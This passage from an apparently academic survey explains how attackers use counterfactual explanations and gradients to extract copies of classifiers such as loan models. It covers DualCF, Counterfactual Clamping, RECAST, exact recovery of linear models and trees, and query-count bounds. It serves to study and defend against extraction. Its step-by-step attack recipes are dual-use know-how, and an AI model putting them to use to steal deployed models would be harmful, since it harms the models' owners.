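| Ordinary labels (2020) | inputs and their counterfactuals | as a full example of its new label | no, but they help |
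| DualCF (2022) | each counterfactual and that counterfactual's own counterfactual | as a full example of its new label | yes |
| Counterfactual Clamping (2024) | inputs, and counterfactuals for refused inputs | with a penalty only if the substitute scores it too low | no |
| RECAST (2026) | refused inputs, approved inputs, and counterfactuals for refused inputs | as a partial example of both labels | no |

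### DualCF

Wang and colleagues solve the problem by sending the counterfactual back to the service, which returns a second counterfactual with the original decision. The two counterfactuals lie close to the boundary, on opposite sides and at similar distances, and the attacker trains on this pair without the original input.

Suppose the bank's counterfactuals always land slightly past the 0.70 boundary, scoring 0.72 if approved and 0.68 if refused. The midpoint of the pair then scores exactly 0.70, wherever the original applicant was. If the boundary is curved, the midpoint is only approximately on it, and each pair shows the attacker only one part of the boundary.

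Wang and colleagues found that both points of a pair should be in the same small batch of training examples, since agreement fell when they shuffled the points. A variant called DualCFX also trains on the original input, which raised agreement slightly and requires no further explanation request.

The experiments compared DualCF and DualCFX with the ordinary-label recipe and with two attacks that use only labels. They used two synthetic datasets with two features each, two credit datasets and 506 records of Boston house prices. With few starting inputs, DualCF and DualCFX had the highest agreement on all five datasets, and their results generally varied less over 100 runs.

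These comparisons use equal numbers of starting inputs, but DualCF requests two counterfactuals for each input. Dissanayake and Dutta's later experiments allow a correction for this. They tested DualCFX and the ordinary-label recipe on the credit card and HELOC data, using one substitute with the target's architecture and one with an extra layer. They scored each substitute on held-out records and on uniform points. With 100 starting inputs each, DualCFX led by an average of 4 points across the eight comparisons.

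An attacker using DualCFX with 100 inputs requests as many counterfactuals as one using the ordinary-label recipe with 200. With requests matched this way, DualCFX led in six of the eight comparisons, by an average of just under 2 points. On HELOC with the extra layer, it trailed by 4 points on held-out records (91% to 95%) and by 1 on uniform points. So about half of its apparent lead came from the additional requests.

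DualCF does not work against a service that explains only refusals, because its second request is always about an approved input. Wang and colleagues themselves suggest such one-way counterfactuals as a countermeasure.

### Counterfactual Clamping

Dissanayake and Dutta designed their attack for one-sided counterfactuals. The attacker still trains on the original inputs with their ordinary labels but gives each counterfactual the label 0.5. The label marks the point for special treatment and does not mean a 50% chance of approval. If the substitute gives the counterfactual a score p between 0 and 1, the loss, which is the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

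loss = −k ln p − (1 − k) ln(1 − p) − h(k) if p ≤ k, and 0 if p > k

where h(k) = −k ln k − (1 − k) ln(1 − k) makes the loss zero at p = k. The threshold k is usually 0.5, the substitute's own decision boundary. Setting k = 1 gives the ordinary loss for an approved example.

With k = 0.5, a counterfactual that the substitute scores at 0.3 has a loss of 0.09, so training raises its score. At 0.6 its loss is zero. With an ordinary label, a counterfactual scored at 0.6 still has a loss of 0.51, so training keeps pushing the substitute's boundary away from it. Clamping removes this push, so the refused applicants on the other side can move the boundary up to the counterfactual, close to the target's boundary.

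Dissanayake and Dutta also tried labelling counterfactuals 0.5 and using the ordinary loss. This did worse, probably because it also penalises counterfactuals that lie well inside the approved region and so pulls the boundary too far towards them.

In their main experiment, the target was a neural network with two hidden layers, and the service explained only refusals. They balanced the Adult Income and credit card data so that both labels were equally common. The table gives average agreement in percent over 100 runs, using 400 queries and a substitute with the same architecture as the target.

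| Dataset | Held-out records: ordinary labels | Held-out records: clamping | Uniform points: ordinary labels | Uniform points: clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 91 | 94 | 84 | 91 |
| COMPAS | 92 | 96 | 94 | 96 |
| Credit card customers | 89 | 99 | 95 | 96 |
| HELOC | 91 | 96 | 92 | 94 |

On the credit card records, the spread between runs also fell, from 8.9 points to 0.9. Clamping matched or beat the ordinary-label method when the target was a random forest or a linear model. But these experiments compare two ways of using counterfactuals, so they do not show how much worse an attacker would do without counterfactuals.

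Clamping assumes that counterfactuals lie near the boundary. Suppose the bank sends the refused applicant a counterfactual that scores 0.9, to give applicants a safety margin. The ordinary-label recipe then puts its boundary midway between 0.5 and 0.9, which happens to be the true boundary. Clamping allows any boundary up to 0.9, and training on the refused applicants moves it toward 0.9 unless the data includes other approved applicants who keep it lower.

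Dissanayake and Dutta tested this on HELOC with several types of counterfactual generator. They ran DiCE with four features fixed, as if the applicant could not change them. The nearest-neighbour method returns the closest real approved record. ROAR looks for counterfactuals that stay valid if the bank later changes its model somewhat. C-CHVAE uses a neural network to produce realistic counterfactuals. The table gives average agreement, in percent, with 200 queries.

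| Generator | Held-out records: ordinary labels | Held-out records: clamping | Uniform points: ordinary labels | Uniform points: clamping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest point (straight-line distance) | 93 | 96 | 93 | 95 |
| DiCE with fixed features | 95 | 95 | 93 | 94 |
| Nearest neighbour | 94 | 96 | 94 | 95 |
| ROAR | 93 | 95 | 92 | 92 |
| C-CHVAE | 78 | 82 | 85 | 78 |

Clamping is level or ahead everywhere except on uniform points with C-CHVAE. With 100 queries, it also trailed slightly on uniform points with ROAR, 85% to 87%. The target scored many of the counterfactuals from these generators well above 0.5, which fits the loan example. Clamping also did worse on uniform points in some tests where the substitute had more layers than the target. In one such test, on COMPAS with 100 queries, it scored 85% against 94% on uniform points but 91% against 84% on held-out records.

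Small differences in these tables may be due to chance. Dissanayake and Dutta report results for clamping on HELOC with 100 queries in two tables, apparently in the same setting. One table gives 94% held-out agreement and 92% uniform agreement, and the other gives 90% and 84%. Dissanayake and Dutta note that the figures vary with the data split, the starting weights and the counterfactual generator.

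### RECAST

*RECAST* (Zhao, Krieger and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem of counterfactuals that overshoot the boundary. An attacker, or an outside auditor checking a model for bias, cannot know how far past the boundary a counterfactual lies, so RECAST treats each one as a weaker example of both labels. *Classifier Reconstruction Through Counterfactual-Aware Wasserstein Prototypes* (Zhao, Cao and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper by most of the same researchers, introduced the idea.

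The method uses the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much effort it takes to move one cloud of points onto another. For the version used here, W₂, one finds the way of moving the points that makes the average squared distance smallest, and takes the square root. RECAST builds one new cloud, called a prototype, for refusals and one for approvals. Each prototype Q is a compromise between the inputs P that received that label and the counterfactuals C. It minimises

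(1 − λ) × W₂²(Q, P) + λ × W₂²(Q, C)

where the weight λ says how much the counterfactuals count. If A is the squared distance from the counterfactuals to the inputs with the same label as the prototype, and B is the squared distance to the inputs with the other label, then λ = B / (A + 2B). Suppose that the counterfactuals are twice as far from the refused inputs as from the approved ones, in squared distance. They then get a weight of 2/5 in the prototype for approvals and 1/4 in the one for refusals. The weight never exceeds one half.

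RECAST assigns a new input to the class of the nearer prototype, where each prototype is a cloud of points. The squared distance from an input to a cloud is the squared distance to the cloud's centre plus a constant for the cloud's spread. The inputs equally far from both prototypes therefore form a flat surface, or a straight line if there are two features. A flat boundary takes little data to estimate, but it cannot match a strongly curved one, however many queries the attacker sends.

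Zhao, Krieger and colleagues tested RECAST on Adult Income, COMPAS, HELOC and a dataset of California house prices. They compared it with the ordinary-label recipe and with clamping, and averaged the results over ten runs. A query size of 100 means 100 refused inputs, 100 approved inputs and 100 counterfactuals, 300 points in total. The table gives percent agreement for neural network targets.

| Dataset | Ordinary labels | Clamping | RECAST |
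|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 80.1 | 84.3 | 90.8 |
| COMPAS | 41.5 | 76.5 | 85.5 |
| HELOC | 42.7 | 64.4 | 69.6 |
| California houses | 45.9 | 71.6 | 71.2 |

RECAST also had the highest agreement on all four datasets when the target was a logistic regression, which has a flat boundary itself, or a decision tree. With the tree, it beat the attack Khouna and colleagues designed for trees, but that attack was run only in a version that could not choose its queries as it went along. On HELOC, the spread between runs was 6 to 8 points, so RECAST's 5-point lead over clamping in the table could be chance.

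Three of the figures for ordinary labels are below 50%, so those substitutes did worse than a constant answer, which can always reach 50% when there are two labels. With 100 queries, Dissanayake and Dutta got 93% on COMPAS and 90% on HELOC from the same recipe. Zhao, Krieger and colleagues partly attribute the low scores to how they prepared the data. Their attacker does not know how the target rescales and encodes its features, whereas earlier studies let both models use the same preparation. This is realistic, but the 44-point lead on COMPAS reflects the failure of the ordinary recipe in this set-up more than the strength of RECAST. Oksuz and colleagues also warn against ranking extraction attacks by results from different studies.

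It is more useful to compare RECAST with and without counterfactuals. On Adult Income, adding 100 counterfactuals to 200 labelled inputs raised agreement from 81.6% to 90.8%, a gain of about 9 points. Using a fixed relative weight for the counterfactuals, instead of the one given by the formula, lowered agreement by only 2 points.

RECAST's advantage disappears with more data. On Adult Income, a decision tree trained on labels alone caught up with RECAST at about 1,000 inputs per label. The tree can fit a more complicated boundary as it gets more data, so this result also reflects the limits of RECAST's flat boundary. Zhao, Krieger and colleagues say they designed the method for small samples, not for attacks with many queries.

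They also tested the five kinds of generator on Adult Income. RECAST scored between 91.0% and 92.3% with all of them, while clamping ranged from 73.5% to 90.3% and the ordinary-label recipe from 35.7% to 93.3%. The 93.3%, with DiCE, was the highest score of any recipe. In another test, they trained a logistic regression on Californian census data from 2018 and scored the substitutes on people in Michigan in 2014. With a query size of 100, RECAST reached 86.6%, the ordinary-label recipe 86.4% and clamping 63.6%.

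### What the service can change

Aïvodji and colleagues found that returning more counterfactuals per request, up to seven, helps the attacker. They did not test whether seven counterfactuals for one applicant improve the substitute more than one counterfactual for each of seven applicants. They also varied two DiCE settings, one that keeps counterfactuals close to the input and one that makes them differ from each other. With 1,000 queries and five counterfactuals each, higher values of both settings tended to raise agreement. These settings also make the advice more useful to an applicant, who wants several different options within reach.

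The decision to explain only refusals can matter more than the attacker's choice of training method. On HELOC with 100 starting inputs, clamping with one-sided counterfactuals reached 90% agreement on held-out records and 84% on uniform points. When Dissanayake and Dutta gave clamping all the data that DualCFX collects from both sides, it reached 98% on both. Even training with ordinary labels beat one-sided clamping when it could use counterfactuals from both sides, reaching 94% and 91%.

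Part of this difference comes from the amount of data, because the one-sided attacker has half its inputs refused and gets about 50 counterfactuals, while DualCFX gets 200. To measure the effect of one-sidedness alone, an evaluator should give both attackers the same number of counterfactuals.

How far the counterfactuals lie past the boundary also matters, but requiring higher confidence may move them only slightly. Wang and colleagues had the service return only counterfactuals that the target classified with at least 60%, 70%, 80% or 90% probability, and DualCF's agreement hardly changed. They explain that neural networks learn to be very confident about their training examples, so the probability rises steeply just past the boundary, and a point at 90% can still be very close to it. Generators such as C-CHVAE can place counterfactuals much further inside the approved region, and the choice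 of training recipe then makes a large difference.

Evidence is mixed on how the service's distance measure affects extraction. With few queries on real datasets, Wang and colleagues found that DualCF did better when the service minimised straight-line distance rather than the sum of the changes. In Dissanayake and Dutta's tests on HELOC, clamping reached the same held-out agreement with either measure, while the ordinary-label recipe did slightly better with the sum of the changes.

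Some targets are also easier to copy than others. Dissanayake and Dutta trained targets with different penalties on large weights. Such penalties limit how quickly a model's score can change with its input. For the same number of queries, the attack made closer copies of targets whose scores changed more smoothly. A company that regularises its model heavily may therefore make it easier to extract.

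Whether the explanation service used the training data to generate counterfactuals also made little difference to extraction. On Adult Income with 1,000 queries, agreement was 94.2% when it did and 94.8% when it did not. Hiding the architecture gave little protection either. Aïvodji and colleagues found no significant advantage for an attacker who knew it, and Wang and colleagues saw only small changes when they halved the number of units in the substitute's last layer, increased it by half, or added a whole layer. The COMPAS test in which clamping scored 85% is an exception. The substitute there had four hidden layers and the target three, and a smaller substitute with two layers scored 95% on the same uniform points. An attacker who does not know the architecture and has few queries therefore has a reason to start with a small network.

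## Exact recovery and the number of queries it takes

For linear models, decision trees and random forests, an attacker who gets exact counterfactuals can calculate a copy and prove that it matches the target on every input. The proofs also show how many queries the attacker needs. Most assume that the service always returns the closest counterfactual.

### One counterfactual for a linear model

Suppose a bank approves a loan if 2 × income + savings is at least 1.2. An applicant with income 0.2 and savings 0.1 scores 0.5, so the bank refuses and returns the closest counterfactual by straight-line distance, which has income 0.48 and savings 0.24.

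The attacker subtracts the applicant's values from the counterfactual's and gets (0.28, 0.14). Income rises twice as much as savings, so the bank's weight on income is twice its weight on savings. With weights 2 and 1, the counterfactual scores 2 × 0.48 + 0.24 = 1.2, which is the bank's threshold. She cannot tell whether the bank uses weights 2 and 1 with threshold 1.2 or weights 4 and 2 with threshold 2.4, but both make the same decisions.

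The ratios match because the shortest path from a point to a linear model's boundary meets the boundary at a right angle, and the model's weight vector is also at a right angle to the boundary. This holds for any number of features, so one counterfactual gives all the weights up to a common scale. The same calculation works for logistic regression, which turns a linear score into a probability and compares it with a threshold.

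A service may place its counterfactuals slightly past the boundary. If the bank aims for a score of 1.3, the applicant receives (0.52, 0.26). The changes are still in the ratio 2 to 1, but the attacker would infer a threshold of 1.3. DualCF corrects this with its second counterfactual, here (0.44, 0.22), because the midpoint of the two is (0.48, 0.24), exactly on the boundary. Wang and colleagues prove that one such pair is enough for 100% agreement with a linear model, assuming the service overshoots equally in both directions. If the bank aimed for 1.3 on approvals and 1.18 on refusals, the midpoint would score 1.24.

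Dissanayake and Dutta calculate the chance of recovering a linear model when the bank explains only refusals, which rules out DualCF. The attacker needs a counterfactual for just one refused input. If she draws n inputs at random and the model refuses a share v of the input space, her chance of success is

1 − (1 − v)ⁿ

If the model refuses a fraction v = 0.3 of the input space, n = 10 random inputs give the attacker a 97% chance of at least one refusal. If it refuses only 1% of the space, she needs 299 random inputs for a 95% chance. An attacker who can invent applicants would do better to submit one with no income and no savings, whom almost any lender would refuse. Explaining only refusals therefore gives a linear model very little protection.

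### How the distance measure changes the count

*Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) works out how the number of queries depends on the distance that the service minimises. It focuses on linear models partly because banking rules often favour models that people can inspect.

One counterfactual is enough if the distance is differentiable, which roughly means that the points at a fixed distance from the applicant form a smooth surface. For straight-line distance in two dimensions, these points form a circle. The circle that just reaches the boundary touches it at the counterfactual, and the boundary must be the only straight line that touches the circle there. In general, the weights are proportional to the gradient of the distance at the difference between the counterfactual and the input.

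The attacker must therefore know which distance the service uses. Suppose the bank divides each feature by its typical spread, 0.2 for income and 0.3 for savings, before it measures the straight-line distance. The closest counterfactual is then (0.424, 0.352). Savings rise more than income, although income has twice the weight. An attacker who knows the spreads can divide each feature's change by the square of its spread to get 5.6 and 2.8, which are in the correct 2:1 ratio.

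The Manhattan distance, which adds up the changes, is not differentiable. The points at a fixed Manhattan distance from the applicant form a diamond, and the diamond touches the boundary at a corner. The bank changes only income and returns (0.55, 0.1). Many lines can touch a diamond at the same corner, so the attacker learns one point on the boundary and the fact that savings do not have a larger weight than income. The boundary could be any line

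income + w × (savings − 0.1) = 0.55

with w between −1 and 1. The true value is 0.5.

For some inputs, the decision is already certain because all these lines put the input on the same side. These inputs cover 34% of the square in this example. Otto and colleagues show how to test whether a given input is one of them, using any collection of inputs and counterfactuals. The test also works for someone who has gathered other people's explanations and cannot send queries.

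A second applicant, with income 0.2 and savings 0.5, receives the counterfactual (0.35, 0.5). The attacker now has two points on the boundary, which are enough to determine the line. With p features, she needs p points that together determine the boundary. Otto and colleagues give a method that takes p + 1 counterfactuals, provided that the first input is not on the boundary. The first counterfactual shows the direction in which the service moves inputs, and the attacker uses it to choose the other inputs so that none is redundant. Otherwise, she might ask about an applicant with income 0.3 and savings 0.1 and receive (0.55, 0.1) again.

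In general, the attacker needs at least p queries, because a flat boundary over p features takes p numbers to describe and each Manhattan counterfactual adds only one new number, the size of the change.

Otto and colleagues conclude that a service can protect a linear model better by generating counterfactuals with a distance that is not differentiable, such as Manhattan distance, but the protection is limited. Extracting a model with 23 features, as in the full HELOC data on home equity credit, would take 24 Manhattan counterfactuals. An attacker with labels alone could find 23 boundary points by repeated halving, at about ten labels each, or about 230 in total. Manhattan counterfactuals therefore still cut the number of queries to about a tenth.

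Some services return counterfactuals at a distance from the boundary. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, explain that the closest counterfactuals tend to be unstable. If the bank retrains its model, the new version may refuse someone who followed the old advice. Otto and colleagues define a robust counterfactual as the closest point for which every input within a radius ρ also receives the other decision. With ρ = 0.05, the first applicant's robust counterfactual would be about (0.525, 0.262). An attacker who knows ρ can find a point on the boundary by moving 0.05 from there back towards the applicant.

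The table gives the number of queries that Otto and colleagues find sufficient for a linear model with p features.

| The service returns | Differentiable distance | Other distances |
|---|---|---|
| closest counterfactuals | 1 counterfactual | p + 1 counterfactuals |
| robust counterfactuals, known ρ | 1 counterfactual and 1 label | p + 1 counterfactuals and p + 1 labels |

Counting the labels as separate queries doubles the total, but they usually require no extra queries because a service that explains a refusal has already told the applicant about it. With ordinary counterfactuals, an attacker also needs one label to know which side of the boundary the bank approves.

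Keeping ρ secret would help somewhat more, but with the straight-line distance, the robust counterfactual still gives the ratio of the weights. The attacker can then find the threshold with about ten labels by testing points between the applicant and the counterfactual.

### Curved boundaries

Most models have curved boundaries, so one counterfactual cannot reveal the whole model. Dissanayake and Dutta prove that the line from an input to its closest counterfactual, by straight-line distance, still meets any smooth boundary at a right angle. A ball centered on the input that just reaches the counterfactual has no part of the boundary inside it, because a closer counterfactual would then exist. The ball and the boundary therefore have the same tangent plane at the counterfactual, and the ball's radius is at a right angle to that plane. Each counterfactual thus gives the attacker a plane tangent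 to the boundary.

Suppose the approved region is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two approved inputs stays inside it. The whole region then lies on one side of each such plane. The attacker's copy approves the inputs that are on the approved side of all the planes. These inputs form a polytope that contains the true region, so the copy can err only by approving inputs that the target refuses.

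If the attacker sends n random queries about inputs with d features, the expected disagreement on uniformly sampled points shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/(d−1)) for large n. Dissanayake and Dutta take this rate from a theorem about random polytopes. To halve the disagreement, the attacker needs 2^((d−1)/2) times as many queries.

| Features | Disagreement shrinks like | Increase in queries needed to halve it |
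|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/n² | 1.4 times |
| 3 | 1/n | 2 times |
| 5 | 1/√n | 4 times |
| 11 | 1/n^0.2 | 32 times |
| 21 | 1/n^0.1 | 1,024 times |

The attack also works in principle if the refused region is the convex one, but it needs denser queries because they come from inside that region. Their counterfactuals can then be much farther apart than the queries, which leaves gaps in the copy. When queries come from outside a convex region, their counterfactuals are never farther apart than the queries.

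The decision boundary of a neural network is usually neither convex nor concave. In the many networks that use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, the boundary consists of flat pieces. Dissanayake and Dutta divide the input space into cells so small that the boundary is flat within nearly every cell it crosses. One closest counterfactual per cell then reveals the boundary in that cell.

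Let k be the number of cells that the boundary crosses. For each of these cells, take the share of the input space whose counterfactuals land in it, and let v\* be the smallest such share. With n random queries, the probability of recovering the boundary is at least

1 − k(1 − v\*)ⁿ

With k = 50 and v\* = 0.01, 688 queries give at least a 95% chance of success. With 100 queries the formula gives −17, so it provides no useful bound on that chance. Dissanayake and Dutta say they have no exact way to determine k or the shares for a given model. The number of cells also grows very quickly with the number of features. With 10 features and cells of side 0.1, a boundary of area 1 crosses at least 700 million cells.

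Real attacks need far fewer queries than these formulas suggest. Adult Income has 14 features, so at the convex rate, doubling the queries would cut disagreement by only a tenth. In Dissanayake and Dutta's experiments with Counterfactual Clamping, disagreement on uniform points fell from 19% with 100 queries to 13% with 200 and 9% with 400, whereas the convex rate would predict 17% and 15%. The error also fell faster than that rate when they attacked spherical boundaries, which are especially hard to approximate with flat planes.

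Several things probably contribute to the difference:

- The rate applies as the number of queries grows without limit. A few hundred queries in 14 dimensions may be too few for it to apply.
- The polytope uses only the tangent planes. A trained substitute also learns from the labels and fills the gaps between counterfactuals with a smooth surface.
- The convex theorem allows a boundary to curve in every direction, whereas a real model may depend mostly on a few features.
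- The formula for neural networks requires a counterfactual in every cell, although a single flat piece can cross millions of cells. Trained networks have far fewer flat pieces than they could have in theory.

A company therefore cannot use the formulas to argue that a model with many features is safe.

### Decision trees and random forests

A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold, so it divides the input space into boxes and gives one decision for each box. A random forest combines the votes of many trees, so it also divides the space into boxes. Khouna and colleagues use this structure to recover such models exactly.

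Their attack, the Tree Reconstruction Attack, assumes a powerful explanation service. The attacker chooses an input and a box, and the service returns the closest counterfactual inside that box or reports that none exists. The attack runs as follows:

1. Start a list with one box, the whole input space.
2. Take a box from the list. Ask for the decision at its centre and for the closest counterfactual inside the box.
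3. If a counterfactual exists, cut the box at the new value of each feature that changed, and put the parts on the list.
4. If none exists, every input in the box gets the same decision. Record the decision for the whole box.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the list is empty.

Suppose a bank approves only applicants with income above 0.7 and savings above 0.4. The attacker first queries the centre of the square, (0.5, 0.5). The bank refuses, and the closest counterfactual is at income 0.7, so she cuts the square there. Her query in the left part finds no counterfactual there, so the bank refuses everyone with income up to 0.7. In the right part, the bank approves the centre, (0.85, 0.5), and the closest counterfactual is at savings 0.4, so she cuts there too. Two more queries confirm that each of the two remaining boxes has a single decision. She has recovered the whole model in five queries,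 counting the label and counterfactual for the same input as one query.

At each step, the attacker also knows the minimum agreement between her copy and the bank's model. After two queries, she has confirmed the left part, which covers 70% of the square, so the two must agree on at least 70% of points drawn uniformly from the square. If she stops early, her copy is still usable, because each unfinished box keeps a provisional decision from the query or counterfactual that created it.

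The number of queries can depend on the order in which the attack finds the thresholds. Suppose another bank approves everyone with savings above 0.6. It refuses other applicants if their income is at most 0.55 and refers the rest to a member of staff. The income threshold is closer to the centre of the square, so the attack cuts there first. Both halves still contain the savings threshold, so the attack has to find it twice and uses seven queries in total. Someone who already knew the tree could start with savings and confirm the whole model in five.

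Khouna and colleagues measure this with the competitive ratio, the largest factor by which the attack's number of queries can exceed the number needed by someone who already knows the tree and only has to prove that it is correct. For the tree above, the ratio is 7/5.

If feature i has sᵢ thresholds and there are n thresholds in total, extending all of them across the whole space creates a grid with (s₁ + 1) × (s₂ + 1) × … cells. Their formula for the ratio simplifies to

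(2 × number of grid cells − 1) / (2n + 1)

With two features and ten thresholds on each, the attack needs at most 241 queries, compared with 41 for someone who knows the tree. With the same 20 thresholds spread evenly over five features, it may need 6,249. The ratio between the attack's query count and that of someone who knows the tree therefore has no fixed limit. Khouna and colleagues prove that no attack that repeatedly splits the input space at counterfactuals can achieve a better ratio, wherever it places its queries.

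Real trees are much easier to extract than the worst case. Khouna and colleagues compared their attack with PathFinding, an attack on decision trees that Tramèr and colleagues published in 2016. PathFinding assumes that each answer identifies the leaf the input reached, and it finds the edges of each leaf by varying one feature at a time, without using counterfactuals. Khouna and colleagues' attack usually needed orders of magnitude fewer queries. The gap was smaller for large trees on Adult Income and on student records, the two datasets with the most features.

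A counterfactual gives a threshold exactly, whereas PathFinding has to search for it. Finding a threshold to within 0.00001 by repeated halving takes about 17 queries on a feature scaled from 0 to 1. This comparison does not measure explanation gain, because the two attackers receive different information from the service.

PathFinding does not work on random forests. The next table shows Khouna and colleagues' average results for forests trained on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants.

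| Trees in the forest | Nodes in the forest | Queries for exact recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 487 | 74 |
| 25 | 4,569 | 139 |
| 50 | 9,151 | 148 |
| 75 | 5,691 | 95 |
| 100 | 6,855 | 130 |

Across these forests, doubling the number of nodes raised the number of queries by only about 30%. Many of the trees repeat each other, so a single tree much smaller than the forest can make the same decisions. Since the attack uses one query per box, the decisions of the 100-tree forest fit into at most about 130 boxes.

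COMPAS is an easy case, however, because the processed data have only five features, three of them binary. Khouna and colleagues did not test forests on the other datasets. DualCF and the earlier method of training on counterfactuals as ordinary labelled points also reached 98% to 100% agreement on these forests, with 3,000 queries each. The exact attack needed at least 20 times fewer queries and came with a proof.

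Exact counterfactuals often did not help those two methods. The methods usually copied trees better with counterfactuals from DiCE, probably because these were more varied, even though DiCE does not guarantee the closest one. Only the Tree Reconstruction Attack uses the guarantee that no closer counterfactual exists.

The exact copies also agreed with the target on all 3,000 uniform points in the reference set. This check is useful even when the algorithm has been proved correct, because the code may contain a mistake or the service may not behave as the proof assumes.

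### When the assumptions fail

All these results depend on what the service returns. Otto and colleagues assume exact counterfactuals and features that can take any real value. They point out that real services often use approximate searches to find counterfactuals, and that some features cannot change or have only a few possible values.

If the bank with the rule 2 × income + savings rounds its counterfactuals to one decimal place, the first applicant receives (0.5, 0.2) instead of (0.48, 0.24). The ratio of the changes becomes 3 to 1 rather than 2 to 1, and the attacker's copy agrees with the bank on 94.3% of uniform points. An applicant with no income and no savings receives the same rounded counterfactual, but the ratio is 2.5 to 1 and agreement rises to 96.6%. Rounding matters less for inputs far from the boundary because the error is small compared with the total change. More queries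 would improve the copy, but the proof of 100% agreement does not apply to rounded counterfactuals.

When a service rounds a decision tree's threshold, the copy is wrong in the thin strip between the true and rounded values. If the true threshold is 0.68 and the service reports 0.7, the attacker cuts the box at 0.7, and the left part still contains the true threshold. When she queries that part, the service reports 0.7 again, so the attack cannot finish unless she ignores the strip.

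**Constrained counterfactuals.** Suppose savings cannot go above 1. An applicant with savings of 1 and no income then receives the counterfactual (0.1, 1), and an attacker using the one-query method would wrongly conclude that savings do not count. This affects fewer than 1% of the inputs the bank refuses, and the attacker can recognise them because a value is at its limit.

A permanent restriction has a larger effect. If the bank never suggests a change in savings, every counterfactual changes only income, as with the Manhattan distance in the example above. The attacker can still collect points on the boundary, but needs about as many as there are features. The method fails if all the features that can change are yes-or-no, because a counterfactual can then land far past the boundary.

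For trees, the main difficulty is that the attacker must be able to choose the box, and Magara and colleagues write that deployed services rarely allow this. If she can't choose it and asks about the centre of the left part, (0.35, 0.5), she receives the counterfactual at income 0.7 that she already knows. She learns that the decision is the same everywhere within 0.35 of the centre, but nothing about the corners of the box. A service that lets applicants set a range for each feature would let her choose the box.

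An approximate counterfactual search might return (0.5, 0.3) for the first applicant. This point scores 1.3, and the changes are in the ratio 1.5 to 1, so the attacker gets both the weights and the threshold wrong. The method that collects p points also fails, because the points are no longer on the boundary.

If the boundary is curved, the plane the attacker calculates may be tilted and cut off part of the approved region. The copy approves only inputs that pass every plane, so later queries cannot restore that part.

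The most harmful error in the attack on trees occurs when a search misses a counterfactual and reports that none exists. Suppose this happens in the right part of the square, where income is above 0.7. The attacker records an approval for everyone there, although the bank refuses those with savings of 0.4 or less. The copy is wrong on 12% of the square, and the attack does not reveal the mistake. Comparing the copy with the bank's model at 3,000 points drawn uniformly from the square would find about 360 disagreements.

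## Training a substitute with feature attributions

An attribution gives the attacker numbers about a point she already has, whereas a counterfactual gives her a new point near the target's decision boundary. Attackers have used attributions to calculate a model's weights directly, to supplement predictions when training the substitute, and to choose which input to send next.

### Calculating a network's weights from its gradients

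For the linear loan model, one gradient contains all the weights. Milli and colleagues prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Take an invented network with two units:

score = max(income − savings, 0) + max(2 × savings − income, 0)

If income is below savings, only the second unit is active and the gradient is (−1, 2). If income is between savings and twice savings, both units are active and the gradient is (0, 1). The gradient therefore changes by the first unit's weights, (1, −1), where income equals savings.

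The attacker looks for such changes along a random line through the input space. She compares the gradients at the ends and midpoint of a segment, keeps a half in which the gradient changes, and repeats until she has isolated one change. She needs one search per unit.

A change in the gradient reveals a unit's weights but not their sign. For example, suppose the gradient changes by (1, −2) where income equals twice savings. Either a unit with those weights has become active, or a unit with weights (−1, 2) has become inactive. Determining which happened takes about two more predictions per unit.

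For a network with h hidden units, the attack takes on the order of h log h queries, however many features the input has. An attacker who sees only scores needs a number of queries at least proportional to h times the number of features. With 100 units and a 784-pixel image, ignoring constant factors, that is about 460 queries for the gradient attack and 78,400 for the attacker who sees only scores. The proof assumes that gradients are exact and that no unit's weights are a linear combination of the others', which rules out networks with more hidden units than input features. Milli and colleagues leave open whether the result extends to deeper networks.

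### Training on explanations as well as predictions

For deeper networks, Milli and colleagues train a substitute to match the target's gradients and predictions together:

loss = squared distance between the two gradients + λ × prediction loss

The weight λ sets how much the predictions count. On handwritten digits, a substitute for a small convolutional network needed 10 queries to reach 95% accuracy when each query returned a gradient, and 1,000 when it returned only a prediction. Each gradient has at least 784 numbers, so the 10 queries give the attacker nearly as many numbers as 1,000 predictions with ten class scores each.

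Gradients reduce the number of queries less for larger models. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they cut queries about 100-fold for the small network but only about 10-fold for VGG11 and ResNet-18, which are much deeper. When the attacker used a ResNet-18 to copy a VGG11, gradients helped very little. All these results are based on accuracy on the true labels, not agreement with the target.

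The same training works with other attributions. Yan and colleagues used four kinds in their 2022 attack, which gained at most 1.25 points on digits and 9.25 on CIFAR-10. The 2026 review by Oksuz and colleagues also reports gains of up to 1.53 points on pictures of clothing and 7.45 on a second set of colour photographs. Predictions alone probably gave good copies on digits and clothing, so attributions could add little.

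In *Explanation-based data-free model extraction attacks*, Yan and colleagues add an explanation loss to an attack that needs no real images. The resulting attack beat two that don't use explanations on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The comparison does not isolate the gain from explanations, because neither of those two was the same attack without the explanation loss.

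Ma and colleagues extended the idea to graph neural networks, which classify structures such as molecules. Explanations for these networks mark the parts of a graph that mattered most to a prediction. The attacker trains the substitute to agree with these explanations and also uses them to create more training graphs. On NCI109, a set of chemical compounds, this raised agreement by 11.59 points over a prediction-only attack. According to the review, the gain varied with the network's architecture and the explanation method, so this figure does not reliably indicate how much another service would disclose.

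If the attacker wants matching explanations for their own sake, an evaluator should compare the two models' explanations on inputs the attacker did not train on. Otherwise, the score mostly measures how well the substitute fit its training data.

### Generating inputs, and the effect of processed gradients

An attacker without suitable images can train a generator network to produce inputs on which the substitute and the target disagree, then train the substitute on the target's answers to those inputs. To improve the generator, the attacker needs to know how the disagreement changes with each pixel, which depends on the gradients of both models. The attacker can calculate the substitute's gradient directly but normally has to estimate the target's with extra queries.

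*MEGEX* (2021) takes the gradient from the explanation. According to the 2026 review, a substitute trained this way reached 81% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 2.5 million queries, while a closely matched attack without explanations needed 20 million. At Google's 2016 price of $0.50 per 1,000 predictions, this would cut the cost from $10,000 to $1,250. With 20 million queries, the gradient attack reached 91.6%.

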